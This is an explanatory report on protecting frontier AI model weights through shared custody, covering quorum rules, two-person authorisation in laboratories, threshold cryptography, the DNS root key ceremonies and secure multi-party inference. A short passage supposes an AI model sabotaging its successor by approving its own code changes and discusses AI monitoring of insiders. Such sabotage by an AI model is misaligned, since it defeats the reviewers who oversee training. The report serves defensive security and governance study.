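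The founders could instead change the votes to match the keys. Intelsat, the satellite consortium that MacAskill uses as a historical model, moved partly in this direction. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, though important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. A later agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40%. Under the text of that agreement, which Japan's space agency JAXA has published, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of their votes. A member with 40% could therefore block such a decision only if three others joined it.

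The European Union has a comparable safeguard. Its members normally pass laws when 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population, vote in favour, and the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires at least four states for a blocking minority. With nine founders, Intelsat's "all but three" is the same as the six-key rule. It would fit MacAskill's encryption but remove the American veto, and he doubts that the United States would accept much less influence than his plan gives it.

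Weighted votes are awkward to build into keys. The simplest method is to give a large member several shares, but an attacker who captures that member gets them all. Ray and Saraswathi note that existing compact threshold signatures handle unequal weights poorly, although researchers have proposed a scheme that supports them.

### Replacing members and changing the rules

Founders may lose their share of the key, leave the project or elect a government that the others no longer trust. A quorum of the current holders can then reshare the key, using their shares to create new ones for a new group without ever assembling the key. Shoup (2025) presents a simple method that suits occasional changes and groups of up to about 13 members, so nine founders would be within its range.

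Resharing doesn't disable the old shares, however. If a departing founder and five others kept theirs, they could still recover the old key. The project would have to trust them to delete the shares, or re-encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy every copy of the old file.

Fixed terms make replacement routine, but they also give whoever controls an election a chance to gain power over the council. Arbitrum's council has 12 members and a quorum of nine, and voters replace half of it at a time. Six new members can't act alone, but they can block a decision, which takes only four. On Optimism, the sitting council must sign the handover to its successors, so members who had lost an election could in principle refuse to leave. For the council of ENS, a naming service on Ethereum, katherine.eth's proposal *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council* pairs a 5-of-8 quorum with a binding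 appointment agreement and a way to remove members who exceed their mandate.

The power to change the quorum needs at least as much protection as the model. If five founders could amend the rules, they could lower the quorum from six to five and then unlock the weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes proposed AI hardware that would accept new rules only if enough parties named in advance approved them. Different updates could require different approvers, and an update could change the rules for later updates. The hardware's designers would therefore need to set the highest quorum for changes to the approval rules. Ordinary secret sharing has some built-in protection, because six founders would have to reshare the key before a lower quorum could take effect.

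But a very high threshold for amendments can preserve an arrangement that no longer suits most members. The IMF needs 85% of the votes to change its members' quotas, which largely determine their votes. The United States is the only country that can block such a change alone. Forethought reports that China and Europe have too few votes and the United States too many, and that the rule is holding up a redistribution.

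Having no agreed procedure is worse. The team behind Scroll dissolved the project's 9-of-12 council on its own, even though part of the council's job was to check the team's honesty. L2BEAT thinks the change should have gone to a token-holder vote, with a delay of at least 30 days instead of the usual seven.

Some quorums fall automatically over time. Under Intelsat's first agreement, the extra 12.5% that the United States needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days for decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. Ray and Saraswathi find that an owner who may gradually lose keys should usually let the threshold fall over time, unless thieves are gaining access much faster than the owner is losing it. A falling quorum would be risky for decrypting weights, because a government that wanted the model could just wait for the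 quorum to fall.

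## Two-person rules inside laboratories and data centres

Frontier developers already use one form of split control on their own staff. Under two-party authorisation, an employee needs a colleague's approval to access the model weights. This is a 2-of-n quorum in which everyone works for the same company.

### How an access request works

Suppose an engineer needs to find out why a model gives different answers on two groups of chips. She has no standing access to the weights, so she files a request explaining why she needs it and confirms her identity with a physical security key. A colleague who isn't working on the problem reads the request and approves or refuses it. If he approves, she gets access that expires automatically after, say, two hours. A log records the request, the approval and what she did, so security staff can look for anything unusual.

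Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended two-party control for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and argued that even young laboratories could manage it. In May 2025 the company announced that it had two-party control for its model weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), access requires a security key, a written justification and a second person's approval at the time of the request, and is automatically time-limited. Anthropic introduced these measures with Claude Opus 4, among more than 100 new controls.

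The rule works best against outsiders. A hacker who takes over one engineer's account still needs someone else to approve a request, and security staff have fewer people to watch when few people have access at any one time. But Anthropic acknowledged that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce. An inspector should ask for the list of exceptions early, because a thief will look for the easiest way in.

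### What the laboratories have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to maintaining or improving its 2025 protections. Anthropic may change the details as long as the replacements are at least as robust, so it hasn't quite promised to keep the two-party rule itself.

OpenAI described a similar system in 2024, in which access to storage that holds its weights needs approval from more than one party and expires after a set time. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists the security of model weights as a component they share. However, a company can promise to secure its weights without promising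 that two people will approve each use of them.

These commitments are mostly voluntary. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They doubt that self-regulation is adequate when companies compete and take inconsistent approaches. Their strictest option would let a government body inspect laboratories in person, test their defences and suspend their operations. California already requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic's covers the protection of weights, but a framework doesn't show whether reviewers read the requests they approve.

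### The nuclear precedent

The US military has a stricter version of the rule for nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon or certain components. Both must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step, and both must be positioned to see it. The military calls the areas where nobody may be alone "no-lone zones".

Two-party authorisation at a laboratory is weaker than the nuclear two-person rule because a colleague approves an engineer's access but usually doesn't watch what she does with it. If she asks for access to debug a model and then copies it, his approval doesn't stop her. To match the nuclear rule, he would have to follow her commands as she typed them and be able to interrupt.

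Checks can fail even when several people are present. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and meant to move them without nuclear warheads, but six still had theirs. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The warheads had been missing for roughly 36 hours without anyone knowing when a ground crew there noticed them, about nine hours after the bomber landed.

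The Air Force's investigation, which Major General Richard Newton presented that October, found that airmen had omitted a series of checks. Those in the storage area didn't examine the missiles properly, and those who prepared and moved them didn't catch the mistake. The bomber's navigator then inspected only the missiles on one side, which happened to be the harmless ones. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2008 that attention to the nuclear mission had declined since the Cold War.

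A laboratory that adds a third or fourth approver may get much less protection than multiplying their error rates suggests, because the approvers may not be independent. Four independent crews that each missed one problem in ten would all miss the same problem only once in 10,000 times. The crews at Minot were not independent, because they worked in the same organisation with the same lax habits and each could assume that an earlier crew had checked.

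### What the SL5 draft would add

A draft standard for AI laboratories comes closer to the nuclear rule. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes defences for the top level of RAND's scale, which are meant to counter a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The non-profit task force behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

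The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. People at the top level, who handle the weights, fill in a background questionnaire modelled on the one for American security clearances. Investigators interview them and their references, and the company rescreens them every 13 months. Employees with sensitive access must also report foreign contacts, and those at the higher levels must report travel. At least one of the two people who authorise an operation on the weights must come from the top level.

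A company can enforce a two-person rule with approval software or by dividing a cryptographic secret between the two people. Dividing the secret is probably safer, because an administrator who controls the approval software might be able to approve their own request.

Thiergart and colleagues propose even stricter rules for code. They would keep the weights in isolated networks called weight enclaves, where only tested and cryptographically signed code could run. Engineers could not open interactive sessions there to experiment. By comparison, Anthropic in 2025 required extra reviews for some code changes, signatures on all changes to the most sensitive code, and a designated team for critical parts of it. It also used its model Claude to help review routine changes.

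The draft requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times in any area with access to the protected models. Only top-level staff may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, must be supervised continuously and have their actions recorded. Interlocking doors stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside.

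Current practice is well short of this. In its October update, Anthropic (2026) reported building prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. It had not focused on physical controls of the same standard. It added data-centre security to a list of improvements due by July 2027, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

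The draft's requirements may also be too weak to stop the attacker it describes. A private company can't search government intelligence files when it vets an employee, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. The company's own security chief would certify that a building met the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list private vetting and self-certification among their open questions and think government involvement may be necessary.

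### Which actions need two people

The draft lets each company decide which actions need a second person, but emphasises operations that involve the weights or the keys protecting them. A sensible minimum would cover four kinds of action.

| Action | What one person could do alone | What the second person should check |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or moving weights | Steal the model | The destination, the amount of data and the reason |
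| Changing access rules | Give an accomplice permanent access | Who gains access and when it ends |
| Altering training code | Weaken safety training or plant a hidden behaviour | Whether the change does only what its author describes |
| Disabling logs | Conceal any of the other three | Why logging has to stop and what replaces it |

Companies could easily leave access rules and logs out of the two-person rule, because changing them doesn't involve touching the weights. An administrator who can change the access rules without a second person's approval can exempt himself from the two-person rule.

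One person should usually be able to stop a model, even if restarting it takes two. The American government's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when protecting public safety requires an immediate response.

A rule about weights also does little to control who uses the model. In 2026, contractors at several data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an Anthropic API key and used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, and the access remained available for several weeks. The contractors took no weights, so even a perfect two-person rule for copying weights would not have stopped them.

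### When approval becomes a formality

Approval times are the easiest warning sign to measure. A reviewer who approves a 300-line change to training code after eight seconds has not read it. Other signs are a year without a refusal, justifications that just repeat the word "debugging", and two colleagues who always approve each other's requests. Reviewers who report to the requester are also a concern, because refusing could harm their careers. The security team could test the system by submitting improper requests and counting how many are approved.

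Who chooses the reviewer also matters. Suppose 50 employees can request and approve access, and each independently has a 1% chance of secretly working for a thief. The chance that at least two of them do is about 9%, and if requesters choose their own reviewers, those two can simply approve each other. If the system picks the reviewer at random, a corrupt requester has at best a few chances in 49 of getting an accomplice, and each honest reviewer might report the attempt. Reducing the group to ten lowers the chance of at least two corrupt employees to about 0.4%. The SL5 draft similarly recommends rotating approval duty to make collusion harder.

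If one copy of an AI model writes a code change and another reviews it, both may overlook the same flaw, and a model trying to sabotage its successor could approve its own work. Anthropic plans, by January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. This should help find patterns that a busy reviewer would miss. But changes to training code or access rules should still need approval from a person who understands them.

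### The cost to research

The usual objection is that a second approval slows research. If a team makes 40 requests a day and each takes a reviewer 15 minutes, the reviews take ten hours of skilled work a day, and the researchers lose more time waiting. A company in a close race will be tempted to speed up reviews by telling reviewers to trust their colleagues.

A laboratory would do well to reduce the number of requests for direct access to model weights. Anthropic's plans, online since October 2024, include research tools that let staff work without such access (Anthropic, 2026). A researcher who only needs a model's answers can send it questions, which leaves reviewers more time for the few requests that could lead to someone copying the weights. With such tools, the ordinary two-party rule is probably a small burden for the protection it gives. The SL5 restrictions would be much more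 burdensome, especially the ban on interactive coding, and Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

### Cloud staff and executives

Two-person rules may work least well against the people with the best opportunities to steal a model. In its 2025 security standard, Anthropic aimed to protect against "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to systems that process weights. It classed anyone who had lasting access, or could request temporary access, as a "sophisticated" insider and put the risk from such people outside the standard's scope. Two-party control still applies to them, but Anthropic did not claim to be highly protected against them. In its announcement, the company said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

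Cloud providers complicate this further because their employees run the machines that store or use the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that Anthropic's RSP security standard covers corporate espionage teams, and argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval for access. But if a partner's executives can request access to the systems that process weights, they count as sophisticated insiders, and the standard does not cover them. A developer should therefore find out who at each provider can reach its weights, and whether those people need approval from someone at the developer or only from a colleague.

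Executives have a different advantage, which is authority over the reviewers. A chief executive who asks for a copy of the weights is much harder to refuse than a junior engineer, and can replace the head of security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that once AI can automate research, the whole industry should have controls that prevent even a chief executive from getting around a company's rules on using its models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February 2026 rewrite, reports that the company thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. That may be reasonable for expensive defences against foreign states, but it's less convincing for a rule that the chief executive can't approve exceptions alone, because such a rule would cost very little.

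### Two employees, one party

A two-person rule can protect against one dishonest engineer because the other may refuse to approve the request. It doesn't protect in the same way against the company's owner, who can order both engineers to approve a request and dismiss them if they refuse. A government with power over the company can also order it to hand over the model. The engineers might resign or alert the press, but others could take their places.

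A company with 500 approvers therefore adds only one effective party to a multinational scheme, however carefully they review each other's work. Hiring more approvers or moving some to an office abroad changes little while the same owner can replace them.

The second approval can restrain the company only if it comes from someone the company can't dismiss, such as an employee of an outside institute, preferably in another country. This person would need to see the logs directly and have enough training to understand the requests. Unlocking the weights would also have to require the outsider's key, because a company that controlled the approval software could otherwise remove the outsider from the list of approvers.

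## Dividing the stored weights with threshold cryptography

Existing cryptography can secure a stored model so that only a quorum of custodians can decrypt it. The developer encrypts the weights, and each custodian holds a share of the key.

### How Shamir's scheme works

Shamir's method of secret sharing relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while someone who knows only two can't tell where the rest of the curve runs. The person or machine that divides the secret, called the dealer, chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret value and gives each custodian a different point on the curve.

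Suppose the secret is 13, and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, say 10 and 2, and forms

f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x²

The arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning the dealer divides each result by 17 and keeps only the remainder. The first custodian gets 8, the remainder from f(1) = 25, and the second gets 7, the remainder from f(2) = 41. The other three get 10, 0 and 11 in the same way. The dealer then destroys the formula.

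To recover the secret, the first three custodians multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results:

3 × 8 − 3 × 7 + 1 × 10 = 13

The multipliers depend only on which custodians take part, so they needn't be secret. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 would use 10, −15 and 6 and get 166, which also leaves a remainder of 13.

If only the first two custodians cooperate, they can calculate that the secret is the third share plus 3, but the third share could be any number from 0 to 16. Each value gives a different secret, and because the dealer chose 10 and 2 at random, the first two shares contain no information about which secret is correct. A faster computer therefore wouldn't help. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) states the general result that k − 1 pieces reveal "absolutely no information" about the secret. The two custodians would still have a one-in-17 chance of guessing 13, so real systems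 use a much larger prime number. With a 256-bit key, the chance of a correct guess is about one in 10⁷⁷.

### One short key for a very large file

The custodians could apply Shamir's method to the weights themselves, but every share would be as large as the original file. Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes, so nine founders would store about 25 terabytes in total, and six of them would have to send a combined total of almost 17 terabytes to one place to open the model.

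It is much easier to encrypt the weights with an ordinary cipher such as AES-256 and split only the key among the custodians. The key is 32 bytes long and each share is about the same length, short enough to print on a card. Encrypting the weights takes about 23 minutes at two gigabytes a second. The custodians can then keep a copy of the encrypted file in every member country, so that a fire or seizure in one country doesn't destroy the model.

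Forethought's plan differs slightly in that each founder gets a part of the encrypted weights. If the project simply cut the file into nine parts, it would need all nine to rebuild it, and one founder could make the model permanently unusable by losing a disk. Storage companies solve this problem with erasure coding, which adds enough spare data for any six pieces to rebuild the file. Each piece of Kimi K3 would then take up about 0.47 terabytes. The founders would still need to share the key, because six of them could rebuild only the encrypted file, and whoever held the key would decide whether to open it.

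Dividing the encrypted file among six sites can still be a useful addition. A thief who breaks into one country's store gets only a sixth of the file, which limits the damage if somebody later breaks the cipher. However, all six sites have to be working and connected before anyone can use the model. This addition is sensible for a backup that the custodians expect to open once a year.

### Making a key that nobody has seen

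The dealer in Shamir's scheme knows the whole secret, so a dishonest dealer could keep a copy. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each custodian picks a random number and divides it among the whole group by Shamir's method. Each custodian then adds up the shares they have received, and the totals are shares of a key that nobody has calculated, which is the sum of the random numbers. If three custodians pick 4, 11 and 15, the key is 30 modulo 17, which is 13.

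An ordinary cipher needs the whole key in one machine, however, so custodians who each hold a share of a key can't use it on the weights directly. The usual solution is public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock something with a public key but only the matching private key opens it. The custodians generate the private key in shares. The developer's machine makes a fresh file key, encrypts the weights with it, locks the file key with the custodians' public key and erases the unlocked copy of the file key. To open the model later, a quorum of custodians each carry out part of the unlocking on their own machines, which recovers the file key without ever putting the private key together in one place.

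### Checking, refreshing and replacing shares

A custodian can cheat when the group recovers a key. Suppose the third custodian in the earlier example submits 11 instead of 10. The group calculates 14 and the file doesn't open, but the others can't tell who lied. If the cheat has seen the other two shares, he can redo the sum with his real share and get 13, which is the key, while the others think the unlocking failed.

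The dealer can publish a digital fingerprint of every share so that everyone can check the shares custodians submit. But a malicious dealer could still hand out shares that don't fit together, and the custodians might not find out until they needed the model in an emergency. Verifiable secret sharing lets them confirm, when they receive their shares, that all the shares lie on the same curve.

Shares also become less safe over time, because a thief may steal one this year and another the next. To refresh them, the custodians jointly create a second curve that hides the number zero, and each adds their point on it to their share. With the curve 2x + x², the five shares become 11, 15, 8, 7 and 12. Any three still give 13, but a thief who combined the first custodian's old share with the new shares of the second and third would calculate 4 instead of 13.

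Like resharing, refreshing doesn't revoke the old shares, because the key is still 13. If the first three custodians kept their old shares of 8, 7 and 10, they could still open the file. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the old shares become useless only when at least three custodians (a blocking group) erase theirs, and nobody can prove that they have erased a number.

To reshare the key with a new group, each of three old custodians treats their share as a new secret and divides it among the new members. Each new member then combines the pieces they receive, using the same multipliers, 3, −3 and 1, to get a share of the original key. The new group can have a different size and quorum.

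Custodians can recover from a lost share in much the same way, as long as a quorum of shares survives. The nine founders could rebuild up to three lost shares. If they lost a fourth before doing so, they would permanently lose the encrypted model unless somebody had another copy of the key or the weights.

### The internet's root key

An international group has used this kind of arrangement since 2010 to protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. One root key is used to authenticate the top level of the system, so computers can check whether an answer is genuine. IANA, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, manages the key as part of ICANN, a non-profit based in California.

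ICANN keeps the root key in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules, at one site in El Segundo, California, and another in Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven outside officers, and each officer has a physical key to a safe deposit box containing a smart card. Any three of the seven cards activate the device. Seven more outsiders hold shares of a separate key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild that key.

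IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the device to generate the backup key internally and export it only in shares, so that no person or organisation ever holds the whole key. The holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. This is a sensible precaution for any scheme in which people might go a decade without using their shares.

The custodians are quite independent of one another. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland, and no country has more than one officer at either site. The role is closed to people directly affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone.

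Four times a year, at least three officers travel to one of the sites and stay while the device signs what the DNS needs for the next three months. The latest ceremony took place in Culpeper on 12 November, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) includes the script, computer logs and camera footage so anyone can check what happened.

The quorum has caused less trouble than equipment and travel. In February 2020 the lock on one of the El Segundo safes failed. A locksmith needed 20 hours to drill it open, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), and the ceremony was late for the first time in ten years. It went ahead that week only because three officers could stay a few extra days, as one of them recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020).

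Two months later the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Four of them sent their safe-deposit keys in tamper-evident bags to ICANN employees in Los Angeles and watched the ceremony online. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says the organisation planned to produce nine months of signatures at once, to avoid another ceremony that year. This was a reasonable way to keep the internet running, but for that day ICANN's own staff held enough keys to meet the quorum, and the outside officers could have objected to what the staff did but not stopped it.

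The next failure came in 2023, when the only manufacturer whose devices met ICANN's security requirements left the business. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) notes that the devices could not transfer a key to another vendor's product. ICANN abandoned the root key it had just generated and made another in 2024, according to a timeline from NOG.FI, a group of Finnish network operators. The abandoned key was due to enter service in about 2025, but its replacement did not do so until 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, mentions reports that the change affected some systems. Custodians of model weights should therefore make sure they can move their shares between at least two manufacturers' devices.

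The root key shows that people from many countries can operate a quorum reliably for 16 years, but it is much weaker evidence that a quorum can protect something from the host state. Both sites are in the United States, and IANA's policy requires each to store everything needed to activate the devices. The smart cards all share the PIN 11223344, which appears in the policy. In principle, American officials who took over a site could use the root key with a locksmith's help and without any foreign officers. The officers' main protection is that they would probably notice, because the device's signatures are public.

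The US government had considered a scheme closer to what MacAskill wants. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from 2008, divides the root key itself among several operators. If the operators had been in different countries, no host state could have used the key alone. For model weights, the shares should likewise stay in the custodians' own countries, even though this slows each unlocking.

### What a mathematical discovery could break

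Shamir's scheme doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. It needs only that the dealer's numbers are truly random and that the custodians keep their shares secret. Most of the cryptography around it depends on problems that nobody has publicly solved. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number, and elliptic-curve systems rely on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer would solve both.

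| Part of the scheme | What it depends on | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir shares | Random numbers and secrecy | No mathematical break is possible |
| AES-256 on the weights | No practical attack on the cipher | Anyone with the encrypted file could read it |
| RSA or elliptic-curve key exchange for sending shares | A hard mathematical problem | Anyone who recorded the messages could read the shares |
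| RSA or elliptic-curve public key that locks the file key | The same kind of problem | Anyone with the encrypted file and the locked key could open the model without the custodians |
| RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | The same kind of problem | An attacker could forge a custodian's approval |

There has been more reason to doubt these assumptions since December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found flaws in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Post-quantum cryptography uses different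 mathematics designed to resist quantum computers.

By 6 December, neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected algorithms or explained whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the matter and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks and the text of the US warning, which also says that adversaries are already storing encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

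The main danger for weights is that a spy can copy an encrypted model today and open it once a way to break the encryption becomes available. If the file key is locked with an elliptic-curve public key, breaking that key would let the spy decrypt the model without any of the nine founders. The root key is less exposed because it only signs, and signatures are at risk only once somebody learns to forge them. However, it still uses RSA, and ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would replace it with an elliptic-curve key.

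Post-quantum algorithms are the obvious replacement, and the joint statement says that the new weaknesses do not affect the American standards. However, Anthropic had published separate work on lattices, the mathematics behind several of these algorithms. Johnson reports that it found theoretical weaknesses in two of the algorithms, including ML-KEM, though not serious enough for anyone to stop using them. AES has held up better. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use.

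For long-term storage, the safest choice is probably to encrypt the weights with AES-256, split the key into Shamir shares, and have couriers deliver the shares by hand, so that secrecy doesn't depend on any public-key system. The drawback is that the whole key has to exist in one machine when the dealer divides it and again when the custodians recover it. Avoiding this requires a public key, in which case a project could encrypt the AES key with two unrelated systems, one inside the other, so that an attacker would have to break both.

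### The copies outside the lock

Encryption protects only the encrypted copy of the weights. By the time a developer hands over a finished model, its weights have been on training clusters, backup disks and test servers, and many employees may have had access to them. The custodians can open the encrypted file and check that it contains a working model, but they can't confirm that no other copy exists.

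Forethought's plan has this gap too, because the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Unless the custodians supervise the machines from the first day of training, the contractor will have the complete weights before any founder receives a share. Encrypting each intermediate version as the training run saves it would reduce the number of unencrypted copies, but the training machines must still hold the current weights.

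The second gap appears when the custodians agree to use the model. Six founders supply their shares, and a machine recovers the key and decrypts the file. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and the decrypted weights. With the key, the operator could open the stored file again without asking anyone. The founders could re-encrypt the file with a new key after every use, but this wouldn't affect a copy of the decrypted weights. The key also can't limit how the weights are used, so founders who unlock a model for a week of safety tests give the operator everything needed to release it.

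A model that serves customers needs its weights decrypted all day in every data centre that runs it. Encryption therefore does little against the American takeover that MacAskill fears, because half of the project's data centres would be on American soil. His plan calls for dividing the encrypted weights "if technically feasible". This is already feasible for stored weights, using methods that banks and cryptocurrency companies use every day. Threshold cryptography therefore suits models that nobody is running, such as backups, retired models and ones that the custodians consider too dangerous to release. Protecting a model in daily use requires either secure enclaves or ways of computing on weights that stay divided.

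## Keeping the weights divided while the model runs

Custodians have three ways to run a model without giving anyone a readable copy of its weights. They can compute with shares of the weights, give each party different layers of the model, or combine the weights only inside a chip whose contents its owner cannot read. Only the chip method has run a large model at nearly full speed in published tests, but it depends more than the others on a few American companies.

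### Calculating with shares

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties run a program on data that none of them can see. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu et al., 2023) uses it to run language models across three parties. It splits each weight, and each number in a user's question, into three random-looking pieces that add up to the original, and gives each party two of the three.

Suppose a weight is 7, an input is 5, and the parties keep only the last two digits of every result. The weight's pieces might be 12, 31 and 64, which add up to 107. The input's pieces might be 20, 3 and 82, which add up to 105. The first party holds the first and second pieces of each number, the second party holds the second and third, and the third party holds the third and first.

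To add the two numbers, the parties add the matching pieces, without sending any messages, and get 32, 34 and 46. These total 112, which leaves 12.

To multiply 7 by 5, they need the product of every weight piece with every input piece. There are nine such products, and each party can calculate three. The first party gets

12 × 20 + 31 × 20 + 12 × 3 = 896

and keeps 96. The other two get 27 and 12, and the three results total 135, which leaves the right answer, 35. Each party now has one piece of the answer but needs two for the next calculation, so it sends its piece to a neighbour. Before sending, the parties add random numbers that cancel out across the three of them, so the neighbour learns nothing new.

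A layer of a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions like these, and the parties can bundle a large number of them into one exchange of messages. Softmax requires much more communication. It turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, which determine how much attention a language model gives each earlier word. The program has to find the largest score, calculate an exponential for each score, and divide each exponential by their total. Even comparing two scores takes several exchanges, because no party knows either score.

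PUMA saves time by approximating exponentials. It subtracts the largest score from all the others, sets the exponential to zero for any result below −14, and otherwise replaces eˣ with (1 + x/32)³², which the parties can calculate by squaring five times. For x = −1, this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. Even with these shortcuts, PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a model of 7 billion parameters.

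Each party also has to store more data than the original model contains. If each piece is a 64-bit number, a party's two pieces take up 16 bytes per weight, so each party would need about 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, compared with 2.8 terabytes for the original.

PUMA keeps the weights secret only if at most one of the three parties is dishonest and that party still follows the protocol. Any one party can stop the shared service, because the protocol needs all three to run. But any two parties together hold all three pieces of every weight, so the third can't stop them from rebuilding the model and running it on their own.

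### How slow it would be at full size

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems for running language models and similar networks on encrypted or divided data. The largest model tested with conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a size that a system called Sigma reached in 2024 and no system has exceeded since. One later system ran a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypted only part of it. Kimi K3 is about 215 times larger than Sigma's model.

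The audit projects how long some of these systems would take to produce one token with larger models. BumbleBee and NEXUS use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

| System | Published result, 7–13 billion parameters | Projection, 70 billion | Projection, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, two servers and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
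| PUMA, three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee, two parties | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, 32 questions at once | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
| NEXUS, one question | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token.

The rows are not directly comparable, because each system's figures reflect the hardware, network and accounting used in its own paper. Sigma's times exclude the preparation before each run, when a dealer must send the servers a new set of single-use keys. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each set would be about 1.4 terabytes and take 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. A 1,000-token answer would take about 32 hours with all the keys already in place, or about 15 days if the servers had to wait for each set. PUMA's times assume a local network of 20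 gigabits a second and exclude the time needed to process the question.

Das and colleagues fitted a curve to Sigma's results and tested it by predicting the 13-billion-parameter model's time from the smaller models, which came within 7.7% of the measured time. For systems with only one large test, they assumed how overhead grows with model size. Because a 405-billion-parameter model is 31 times larger than anything in the data, they are confident only in the general scale of the overhead for private computation, which is between a thousand and a hundred thousand times that of ordinary computation.

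Shared custody would probably add more overhead than the table shows. In many two-party systems, the company that owns the model holds all the weights, and the protocol hides them from the customer. Multiplication takes more work when the weights are secret from everyone. Also, 55 of the 62 systems assume that all parties follow the protocol, and only four clearly protect against a party that cheats. Governments that distrust one another would need that protection.

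Distance between the machines slows the model further. If one token takes 5,000 exchanges of messages, a round trip of 0.2 milliseconds, which is typical of machines in one building, adds one second of waiting. A round trip of 40 milliseconds, for machines in different cities or neighbouring countries, adds more than three minutes.

Running the model also takes longer with more custodians. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised inference time from under a second to several seconds, even with very small models and no network delays. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested groups of 11 to 63 parties, so protocols for nine founders are possible in principle, but nobody has shown one running anything close to a frontier model.

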